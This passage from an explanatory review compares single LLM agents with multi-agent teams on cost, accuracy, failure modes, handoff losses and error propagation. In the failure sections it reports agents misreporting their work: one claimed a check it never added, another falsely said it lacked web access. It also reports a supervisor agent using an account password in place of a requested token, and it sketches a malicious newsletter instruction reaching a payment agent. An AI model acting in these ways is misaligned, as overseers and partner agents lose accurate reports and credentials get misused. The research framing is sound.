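The study's overhead figures are also easy to misread. Kim and colleagues calculate overhead from the number of turns an architecture takes. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task, independent workers 11.4, peers 26.1, orchestrated teams 27.7 and hybrids 44.3, so the orchestrated team's overhead is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285%. The study also describes these figures as token budgets 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's. Those multiples match the ratios of turns, so they appear to be based on turns, which vary in length, rather than on tokens.

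Kim and colleagues analyzed the tokens in records of runs to estimate error amplification, which measures the extra work caused by coordination failures. With a single agent set at 1, it was 17.2 for independent workers, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for orchestrated teams. These factors don't measure how many more tasks failed. Independent workers failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at between 1.1 and 1.3 for teams. Once their equation included the other measurements, amplification had no significant effect on success by itself, but a high factor lowered the predicted result more on tasks where single agents did better. This interaction remained significant after the adjustment for shared benchmarks (p = 0.030).

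The order of the architectures is still plausible. With independent workers, one agent's mistake goes straight into the result, while an orchestrator has a chance to catch it. Orchestrated teams forgot or ignored an established fact in 8.3% of cases, against a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. More communication did not always help, since misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments affected 12.4% of cases with a hybrid team and 1.8% with an orchestrator. But Kim and colleagues used one amplification value per architecture for all six benchmarks, so these values can't show whether errors spread more on some kinds of task than on others.

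### Questions with a fixed thinking budget

Computation is hard to equalize in tasks with tools, so Tran and Kiela avoided them and limited only the number of tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They took questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require a model to chain several facts. They kept only the four-step questions from MuSiQue. An invented example of a four-step question is "What is the capital of the country where the wife of this novel's author was born?"

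They compared a single agent with five kinds of team:

- a planner, a series of workers who each do one step, and an agent that assembles the answer;
- workers who solve separate subtasks in parallel;
- four workers with different roles, including a fact extractor and a skeptic;
- two debaters who criticize each other's answers;
- several workers who answer the whole question, and a judge who picks one answer.

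The agents in each team shared a budget equal to the single agent's. The table gives average accuracy across both benchmarks and four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Workers in series | Workers with roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
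| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The single agent has the highest average at every budget from 500 tokens up, but at 5,000 and 10,000 its lead over the best team is less than a point. The budget was only an upper limit, and single agents often stopped well short of it. With 10,000 tokens allowed on FRAMES, a single Qwen agent used 1,307 and scored 26.3%, while a pair of Qwen debaters used 4,061 and scored 24.0%. So teams came close at large budgets partly because they used several times as much computation.

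At 100 tokens the teams led by up to eight points. Much of that lead comes from Gemini, which can exceed the requested budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% on FRAMES as a single agent and 65.4% as a series of workers, but reported thinking tokens were 84 for the single agent and 281 for the team. For Qwen and DeepSeek, which had a strict limit, the best team led by 1.6 to 6.2 points. A hundred tokens is too few for either side to reason usefully. The limit also covered only thinking, so the workers' written results may have served as extra, uncounted reasoning.

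Gemini's token counts were also hard to interpret at larger budgets. With 10,000 tokens requested, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported thinking tokens averaged 1,687 on MuSiQue, but its displayed reasoning came to only about 359. Tran and Kiela couldn't determine what the other tokens were, so they compared systems by the budget requested. They also tried asking the single agent to list possible interpretations of the question before answering. This raised Flash's score on MuSiQue from 33.8% to 36.9%, above the debaters' 35.4%. With 5,000 tokens requested, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue from 41.9% to 45.5%, but the debaters scored 47.0%. The debaters' reported thinking-token count was about twice that of the single agent with the longer prompt, so even this result doesn't establish that debate helped.

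The mistakes show a tradeoff between breadth and focus. On MuSiQue with 1,000 tokens, Flash answered 124 questions correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a series of workers. The workers considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent did. On the 72 questions, this breadth often led them to an answer that the single agent never considered. On the 124, they tended to drift away from the question, and in 23 cases they had the right answer in their reasoning but returned another.

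The team's win over the single agent in Tran and Kiela's corruption test also depended on the type of corruption. They corrupted the model's own reasoning after it had finished thinking and before it answered. When they replaced 70% of that text with random tokens, Qwen's accuracy as a single agent fell from 26.0% to 20.0%, while the accuracy of the series of workers fell only from 22.9% to 22.5%. The single agent kept a small lead when they deleted 70% of the words instead, and it also stayed ahead when they inserted 30 irrelevant sentences. Of these changes, the irrelevant sentences are most like what fills up a real agent's context, so the test gives little reason to expect that ordinary clutter favors a team.

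### Automatic and expert designs

A single agent might win such comparisons only because the teams are badly designed. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six frameworks in which software designs the team with self-consistency using five answers. Some of the frameworks choose agents and roles for each question, while others search in advance for a workflow that does well on practice problems. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, and covered graduate-level science, difficult mathematics, software bugs and web research.

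Self-consistency was usually more accurate than a team, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The team's cost includes searching for its design, an expense a firm could spread over many tasks by reusing the design. The typical cost gap was also much smaller than tenfold. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated from the same study that the median team cost 1.6 times as much as self-consistency and 8.1 times as much as a single attempt.

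Jwalapuram and colleagues found that teams did significantly better only on the mathematics questions, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three significant gains ranged from 4.3 to 6.6 percentage points, at 1.9 to 5 times the cost. When they examined the automatic designs, they found agents that had different role names but did the same work, and many designs were essentially self-consistency with additional steps.

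They then built a task that should suit a team. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for many companies and several investors' trades. The question is which investor could first, or last, have reached a given profit or loss. Each investor's part requires only a few of the prices and can be calculated independently of the others. Self-consistency beat the automatic designs on this task too.

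A team designed by experts did far better. One agent turned the question into a structured plan. For each investor, a second agent extracted the relevant prices and a third did the calculations with only those prices in its context. Ordinary Python code ran these two-agent chains in parallel and compared their results. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 96.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 26.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o didn't improve at all, which Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute to its weaker reasoning, so dividing a task well seems to help only if the model can handle each subtask.

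This is the clearest gain from splitting the work in any of these experiments, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers built the problems from a fixed pattern, so the experts knew exactly which information each agent would need. Part of the gain may also come from the code, which never omits an investor or makes a mistake in the final comparison. The result is stronger evidence for a well-designed compound system than for teams of agents in general.

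### One agent in every role

A good workflow doesn't necessarily require separate agents. Many teams consist of one model given several sets of instructions, so Xu and colleagues (*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, 2026) tested whether a single agent could fill every role. Their software keeps one conversation and adds the next role's instructions at each step, so the model still has everything that came before in its context.

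Researchers who built OneFlow, a program that designs workflows automatically, compared a single agent with a team on workflows from OneFlow and a similar program, AFlow. They used GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks of programming, mathematics and reading. With OneFlow's workflows, the single agent matched the team or beat it by up to 0.7 points on all six. With AFlow's, it scored higher on one benchmark, tied on another and scored lower on four, by up to 3.7 points. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-4o mini solved 72.6% when it answered directly, 81.1% as a OneFlow team and 81.4% when a single agent followed the team's workflow. The improvement evidently came from the sequence of steps, since it didn't depend on having separate agents.

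A single conversation can also be cheaper, because the model can store and reuse its earlier computations on the same text. Xu and colleagues estimate that, with ideal reuse, this cuts the cost of AFlow's workflow on HotpotQA, a reading benchmark, from $1.44 to $0.53. In their timing tests with Qwen-3 8B on programming problems, a single agent took 53.5 seconds per problem with AFlow's workflow, and the team took 55.0. With OneFlow's workflow, the single agent was slightly slower than the team.

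Xu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, one agent and a team of copies produce the same results with the same probabilities. The proof assumes that every role sees the same history in both versions, so it doesn't cover restricted components, which matter most for safety. If one agent plays both the reader and the payer in the email assistant, the payer has read the malicious newsletter too. Running all of a team's roles in one conversation can recover performance only by giving up the separation between them.

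One agent also can't reproduce a team of different models, but simply mixing models hasn't helped much. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures on BrowseComp-Plus. Compared with teams made up only of the stronger model, mixed teams scored on average 12.6 points lower with an orchestrator and 2.0 points higher when the agents worked as peers. Xu and colleagues used AFlow to design teams that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and these scored at most slightly higher than the best team built from only one of the two models.

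### Which tasks reward a split

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined results from nine studies, including those of Kim and colleagues, Tran and Kiela, and Jwalapuram and colleagues. In 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the team did not beat the single agent 74% of the time and was 4.2 points less accurate on average. In the 114 comparisons that matched a specific resource, the average gap was only 1.2 points. Extra attempts explain many of the teams' apparent successes. Of 123 teams that beat a single attempt by one model, 53 lost their lead when the model could sample several answers. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the benefits of teams, so the 74% figure applies to these studies and not to the whole literature.

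The task feature that best separates gains from losses is whether the parts can be done independently. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, and Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) scored almost the same, yet teams gained a lot on one and lost heavily on the other. The score is also partly circular, because it includes how badly teams did on the benchmark. A developer would need to judge independence before building the team, but Kim and colleagues identified it mainly by examining completed runs.

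Context length also matters. The single agent did better on PlanCraft's short chains of dependent steps, but fresh contexts did better on the long chains in the ledger experiment. The share-price task had a long context and independent parts, and each agent needed only a small portion of the text. Tran and Kiela's questions, by contrast, fit in a few lines, and each step depended on the one before.

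Teams may also have an advantage when their members start with different information, since agents can then learn something new from each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favored a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favored the right one. Agents that voted without communicating were right 7.7% of the time, and agents that debated were right 18.2%. Random guessing would have scored 25%. A single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate.

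The agents in that test mostly failed to share what they knew. All five mentioned both of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. Debate scored lower than a control in which the agents received messages about unrelated cases (24.8%), so the content of the messages can't explain its lead over voting. A stronger model might exchange the information better. Still, the test shows how much performance can drop when evidence that one agent could have had is divided among several, as some safety restrictions require.

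Sajjadi Mohammadabadi finds that communication can also help when an outside check, such as a program that tests whether code runs, rejects wrong answers more reliably than the agents do, or when the models on the team make different mistakes. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same check in the first case, and have the same models vote without communicating in the second.

By these criteria, the firm with sixty overdue bills has a good case for dividing part of its work. Checking each bill requires only one supplier's correspondence, so separate agents could check the bills in parallel with short contexts. One agent should then use all sixty results to choose which bills to pay this week, because each payment reduces the money left for the others. Paying a single invoice involves little work that can be divided, and if a single agent already gets it right most of the time,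 using a team is more likely to reduce the chance of getting the discount than to increase it.

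## What goes wrong when agents work together, and what gets lost between them?

A success rate shows how often a team fails, but not why. If the paying agent sends the printer £600 instead of £480, the reader may have left the discount out of its message, the payer may have overlooked it, or a third agent may have checked the amount and approved it anyway. Each error needs a different fix. Researchers have therefore gone through the records of thousands of runs to classify the failures and find the steps that caused them. Others have given the same job to one agent and to two, which shows more directly how much performance is lost by splitting it.

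### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 runs from seven frameworks for building teams of agents, on tasks in programming, mathematics and general assistance. The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks, though not on the same benchmarks. Six experts read 150 of the runs without a predefined list of failures and sorted what they found into 14 failure modes. Three annotators then labeled small batches of runs independently and refined the definitions after each batch. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. OpenAI's o1 model labeled the full collection, and its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77.

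| Group | Share of recorded failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), violating the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking of results | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

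Some of the runs show how simple these failures can be. In one, an assistant correctly pointed out that a math problem lacked the information needed to solve it, but its partner didn't recognize that the work was over and kept telling it to continue. In another, a team had to rate the songs in a user's Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asked its supervisor for an access token, and the supervisor looked up the account's password and used that instead, without asking what kind of token the agent needed. In a third, a team wrote an unusable chess program. Its reviewers had confirmed that the code compiled but never tested it against the rules of chess.

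In a fourth run, a handoff went wrong when the team had to fix a bug in Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The agent that searched the code found the cause and wrote out a fix in its own reasoning, but its message to the planning agent contained only the file name and some of the code. The planner then set out to investigate how to change the error handling, which the first agent had already worked out.

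Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the frameworks. ChatDev, which imitates a software company, originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). With clearer roles, including a rule that only a superior could end a conversation, it completed 11 (34.4%). When the agents instead repeated their work in a loop until the chief technology officer agent was satisfied with every review, it completed 13 (40.6%). The loop also let ChatDev use more computation. On HumanEval, an easier programming benchmark, the same repairs raised its score from 89.6% to only 90.3% and 91.5%, respectively.

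The other framework, AG2, solved 84.75% of 200 math problems with GPT-4. A better prompt raised this to 89.75%, but dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it only to 85.5%, not a significant gain. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy by between four and five points. Cemri and colleagues conclude that design matters even when the model stays the same, and the results support this. They also conjecture that better models alone won't remove these failures, but their experiments didn't test this.

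### How many of these failures come from teamwork?

The study had no matched single-agent control, so its percentages don't show how many failures came from dividing the work among agents. Several of the most common failures can also occur with a single agent, which can repeat a step, miss the point at which it should stop or ignore a requirement. Withholding information from a partner and ignoring a partner's input require more than one agent, but they account for only 0.85% and 1.9% of the recorded failures. However, those two figures leave out some cases of information lost between agents. Cemri and colleagues classified the Pylint run as a mismatch between reasoning and action, although the damage came from information missing from the message.

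Studies of single agents have found similar problems, so having the whole history in one context evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. *Claw-Eval* (2026) examined 648 model-task combinations that failed on all three attempts. The most common reason, at 21.9%, was that the agent acted on an assumption without reading the data it had. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs by coding agents that used seven frontier models. Most failures came from what they call epistemic errors (roughly, mistakes about the facts of the situation). The failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

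Cemri and colleagues also studied old models. Most runs used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or earlier models, and 400 used two open-weight coding models. One of these, CodeLlama 7B, repeated steps in 196 of its 200 runs, so the high share for repetition partly reflects a weak model.

Failures also depend on the framework. With the same model and tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups, but 1.56 times as many in checking. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that developers can't tell from an architecture alone which of the 14 failure modes to expect. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) instead derives a separate list of failures from each system's own runs. Feedback based on these lists improved agents in all three applications tested.

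### Failures with newer models

Poor checking remains a problem in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 failure modes to Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect checks separated failed from successful runs better than any other mode. They appeared in 66% of Gemini's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. The gap was about 40 percentage points for the other two models.

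*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the 2026 studies, analyzed 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. The agents used open-weight models with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models. The researchers also had a model label errors in 500 successful debates without telling it how each debate had ended. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both failed and successful debates. The largest difference was in persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep misunderstanding the question after being corrected. It appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Premature agreement appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones.

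Part of this contrast follows from how debates work, because a group that abandons its mistake is likely to end with the right answer. Comparisons of team designs are more informative. Expanding a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, nor did adding a hierarchy or explicit roles, but access to a search tool cut the failure rate on two reading benchmarks from 74.6% to 36.4%. This fits the theoretical result that adding a stage improves the best achievable decision only if it brings new evidence.

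Teams and single agents also tend to fail in different ways. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that teams were much more likely to deadlock on tasks with long chains of dependent steps, because agents waited for each other in a circle. Single agents more often lost track of the available tools as their context grew, and more often stopped before they finished checking their work.

### Finding the agent and step at fault

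Fixing a system after a failure requires finding the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause as the earliest decisive mistake. An agent's mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded had that action been replaced with a correct one and the run continued from there. In the invoice example, the cause is the reader's incomplete message, because a complete one would have led to the right payment.

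Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a slightly different rule, under which a later component is at fault if its job was to catch a mistake and it missed it. Adding an agent that checks amounts would therefore shift the blame for the same overpayment from the reader to the checker. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and allows a single failure to have several defensible causes.

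Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. People designed one of the teams, Magentic-One, and software generated the rest. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the agent and step responsible for each failure, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models did poorly at the same task. With GPT-4o, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best for finding the step, at 14.2%. Both figures are averages over tests where the model was given the correct answer to the task and tests where it wasn't. In Magentic-One's longest runs, with 93 or more steps, accuracy on the step fell to nearly zero.

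Newer models are much better at finding the step that caused a failure. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each log into a graph showing which steps reused earlier results, then trace the error backward through it. The table shows how often each method found the exact step without access to the task's correct answer.

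| Method | Generated teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, best of three methods (2025) | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, reading the whole log | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, with the graph | 55.2% | 29.3% |

Even the best method misses the cause of many failures in the generated teams' logs, which have at most ten steps. In *CatchBench* (2026), which uses similar tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also failed to name the decisive step in about half of the runs.

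Failures may be no easier to diagnose in single agents than in multi-agent systems. Chen and colleagues studied failures from SWE-agent, a single agent that fixes software bugs, and from two multi-agent systems. Using their standard method, they found the decisive step in 29.6% of SWE-agent's failures and in 30.6% and 30.8% of the multi-agent systems' failures. The tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

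Complete records made a bigger difference. Chen and colleagues' method found the right step 30% of the time when it could see everything each component had received and how the system was set up, compared with 17% when it had only the components' outputs. A developer who restricts what components can see should therefore still keep a full log for engineers, even if no component can read it.

### Two agents and two features

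*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the single-agent comparison that Cemri and colleagues' study lacked. Each of its 652 tasks asks for two new features in an open-source program. In the solo condition, one agent adds both. In the cooperative condition, two agents add one feature each, working in separate copies of the code, and can message each other at any time. Software then merges the copies, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. The researchers confirmed that all the features are compatible, but their own solutions to the two features conflicted in the code in 77.3% of tasks, so the agents have to coordinate.

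Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the solo rate. Each agent in a pair could take up to 100 actions, so a lack of computation doesn't explain the drop. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Agents in a pair couldn't see their partner's assignment or code, so the experiment measured the combined performance loss from dividing the work and restricting what each agent could see.

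Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand and found three main causes:

- **Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent clearly described what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In one run, an agent announced exactly where it would insert a new variable, and the merge still failed because the other agent hadn't allowed for it.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner had no access to the other copy and couldn't verify the report.
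- **Poor communication (26%).** One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer. Both then continued with assumptions that might not match.

In the largest group of these failures, the message contained the necessary information but the receiving agent didn't use it, so a longer or more complete message might not have helped. Theories of handoff loss, in which performance falls because a message leaves something out, describe only some of the failures.

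The agents spent up to 20% of their actions on communication. For most models this significantly reduced conflicts between the two versions of the code, but it didn't significantly raise the success rate. When an agent's first message contained a plan, conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agreeing on who edits which lines isn't enough to make two features work together. In one case, a pair divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code should use, and the task failed.

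Hao Zhu, one of the benchmark's creators, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that "a single model is better than two agents sharing the work." The project's later results are more mixed. In May, CooperBench (2026) published a rerun with GPT-5.5 that included a more structured team. One agent led, and both followed a coordination protocol and had a shared task list and a scratchpad for notes.

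| Setup | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents with shared version control | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Structured team | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| Structured team without the protocol | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

The unstructured pairs were now only about five points behind the single agent. The better model may not be the only reason, because these agents could fetch each other's code through version control, while those in the original experiment could only exchange messages. Sharing code also caused a new problem in 32% of tasks, where the two agents copied each other's changes until only one feature was left and then submitted identical versions.

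### Details lost in a briefing

An orchestrator can leave out important details when it describes a job to another agent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, includes a system in which an orchestrator passes coding work to a sub-agent as free text. One job was to build a program that reviews contracts. The program would receive each contract in a field called "file_data", but the orchestrator's briefing didn't mention that name. The sub-agent guessed that the field was called "content", "data" or "b64", so the finished program never read the contract.

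Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost the field name in 4 of 18 builds each, and weaker models lost it more often. Three of the models also worked without a handoff, with one agent reading the specification and writing the code, and in that setup they never failed to read attachments. This is good evidence that the handoff caused the failures. The strongest models tested, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost the name even with a handoff, so a more capable model was enough to avoid the problem here. This conflicts with the view of GitHub engineers quoted in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), who blame handoff failures on "missing structure, not model capability".

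Agents can also misinform each other about what they can do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each have private files and tools. One agent reported that it couldn't access the web because its browser was disabled, although it could have downloaded pages with a shell script. A partner that believed the report would have planned around a limit that didn't exist. The case also raises a security concern, because disabling the browser hadn't cut off the agent's web access.

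In physical tasks, too, messages only partly replace a shared view. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests teams that plan the actions of several robots or other embodied agents. Communication generally helped when each agent made its own decisions, but it made up for only part of the performance lost by not having one component that saw everything. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

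Agents do better in some cooperative games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that coding agents set new records for playing with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked V2, a cooking game, and Yokai, a card game about memory. In Hanabi, where players can see everyone's cards except their own, they averaged up to 21.93 points out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves. The previous best for language models was 17.5. They still scored lower than programs designed for this kind of coordination. Current agents can evidently keep track of a partner in a game with fixed rules, but they have many more details to agree on in a shared software project.

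### Which repairs help?

The evidence for shared records is some of the strongest. CooperBench removed parts of its structured setup one at a time. With every part in place, the agents passed 31 of 50 tasks. They passed 15 of 46 without the scratchpad and 20 of 48 without the task list. A single agent passed 27 of 50, so a team that loses its shared records may also lose its advantage over a single agent.

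The coordination protocol didn't help. The team passed 35 of 50 tasks without it, and in the full test the team's success rate was about the same with or without it. Under the protocol, the lead spent part of its time reminding its partner to mark items as done.

Putting one agent in charge of the final product also seems useful. Both agents in the structured team wrote code, but only the lead combined it into one version and tested the result. The lead typically worked for 2 minutes and 12 seconds after its partner had finished. The lead was also a single point of failure, and in 87% of the team's failures the combined code was so broken that the tests couldn't start. A stricter design would have one agent write all the code while others read, search and advise. That should avoid merge conflicts altogether, but the rerun didn't test it.

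The rerun also recorded no token counts. Two agents, one of which keeps working after the other stops, probably use more computation than a single agent, so giving the single agent the same budget could shrink the structured team's five-point lead.

Rules seem to work better when software enforces them. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a team of agents respond to repeated problems by proposing rules, such as requiring a review of changes to an interface that other code depends on. Once the team adopts a rule, the software uses it to assign work and can block a change that lacks the required evidence. The researchers then gave rules from one project to new agents on another. The agents' code behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules as text, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them.

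On 47 CooperBench tasks, all run with the same model, a single agent passed 26 and a Relic pair passed 28, while ordinary pairs did worse than the single agent. Relic removed the loss from teamwork, but a two-task lead is too small to show that the pair was better. In Du and colleagues' own software projects, Relic teams met 19.8% of the grouped requirements and single agents met 8.2%. The teams used 7.3 million tokens per run and the single agents 3.4 million, so the teams' higher score could come from teamwork or from the extra computation. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of CooperBench's 652 tasks as broken. If they are right, the earlier success rates are too low for both single agents and teams.

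Other proposals would make agents rely less on conversation. *AECP* (2026) has coding agents communicate only through the work they produce. *Claim Plane* (2026) makes each agent declare which parts of the code it intends to change, and software enforces these claims. Its main test, on 30 pairs of CooperBench features, was planned but not yet run when the proposal appeared.

The most direct fix is to pass on the complete state of the task. The sub-agent in *AppSci-Bench* could have received the specification file instead of a summary. In the ledger experiment, handoffs caused little measurable loss when the notes contained everything the next agent needed. But passing on everything can defeat the purpose of a restricted component. If the email assistant's reader forwards the full inbox to the payer, the payer receives the discount details along with any malicious instruction hidden in the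 newsletter.

One possible compromise is a form. The reader could fill in the payee, the amount and any agreed discount, and ordinary code could reject the form if a field is empty. This would save the firm £120 on the printer's invoice without showing the payer any raw email. But the form works only for details the designer thought to include. If the thread also includes an instruction to hold the payment until the printer replaces a faulty batch, and the form has no field for conditions, the payer will send £480 too early.

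## How do errors spread, and can checks stop them?

If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and every step has to be right, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around and ask how long a task can get before the chance of success falls to a given level s. With step accuracy p, the answer is

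ln(s) / ln(p).

If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, a task of about 69 steps has an even chance of success. Raising the per-step success rate to 99.9%, an improvement of less than one percentage point, extends that to about 693 steps, ten times as many.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that errors are independent and never corrected. Under these assumptions, a single agent has the same chance of success as a team. Splitting the task can lower that chance, because an agent that receives a wrong message has no history to compare it with and may accept it as fact. But the handoff is also a convenient place to check the message before the next agent relies on it.

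Single agents build on their own mistakes too. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse an early wrong ID number or diagnosis as if it were correct and reach consistent but wrong answers. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), language models classified 6,967 mistakes from failed software and computer-use runs. Faulty actions made up 45.1% of the mistakes, but only 35% of those actions were original causes. The rest usually resulted from something that had gone wrong several steps earlier. An orchestrator can interrupt this process, which may be why Kim and colleagues measured an error amplification of 4.4 for orchestrated teams and 17.2 for independent workers.

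The simple arithmetic describes some tasks better than others. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models listed the moves of a long puzzle, and their accuracy fell as it would if small random errors accumulated. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, gives a counterexample from Vending-Bench, where models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that go badly wrong and rarely recover. An average error rate per step would predict those runs poorly.

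### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's past mistakes make it less reliable. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

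The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier answers. When the record was fully correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the more often the models failed to add the next number correctly. The scoring didn't penalize a model for starting from a wrong total, so these were new mistakes. Larger models were no more resistant to the effect of earlier errors.

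Qwen3 models that reason before answering did equally well at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that didn't reason first, removing old turns from the context helped keep earlier errors from causing new ones. Telling them to check their own answers only partly solved the problem.

For reasoning models, then, this argument for fresh contexts is weaker than it once was. But these models don't necessarily recover from errors, because a model that adds correctly to a wrong total still gets a wrong total. Earlier steps can also matter within a single response. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had GPT-5.2 predict eight consecutive steps of a puzzle and found that when it got the first step right, it tended to get the others right too.

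### A million steps without an error

The strongest example of checks stopping errors is a million-step run of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed all of them correctly with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers.

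Each agent made one move. Its prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the position of every disk and a procedure for choosing the next move. If the previous agent had moved any disk other than the smallest, the agent had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. The agent returned its move and the new disk positions, and software put both into the next agent's prompt.

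The software collected answers for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose an answer is correct with probability p, and that all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for a vote. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the correct answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Answers of normal length were wrong roughly once in 1,000 times. At exactly that rate, the formula gives:

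| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

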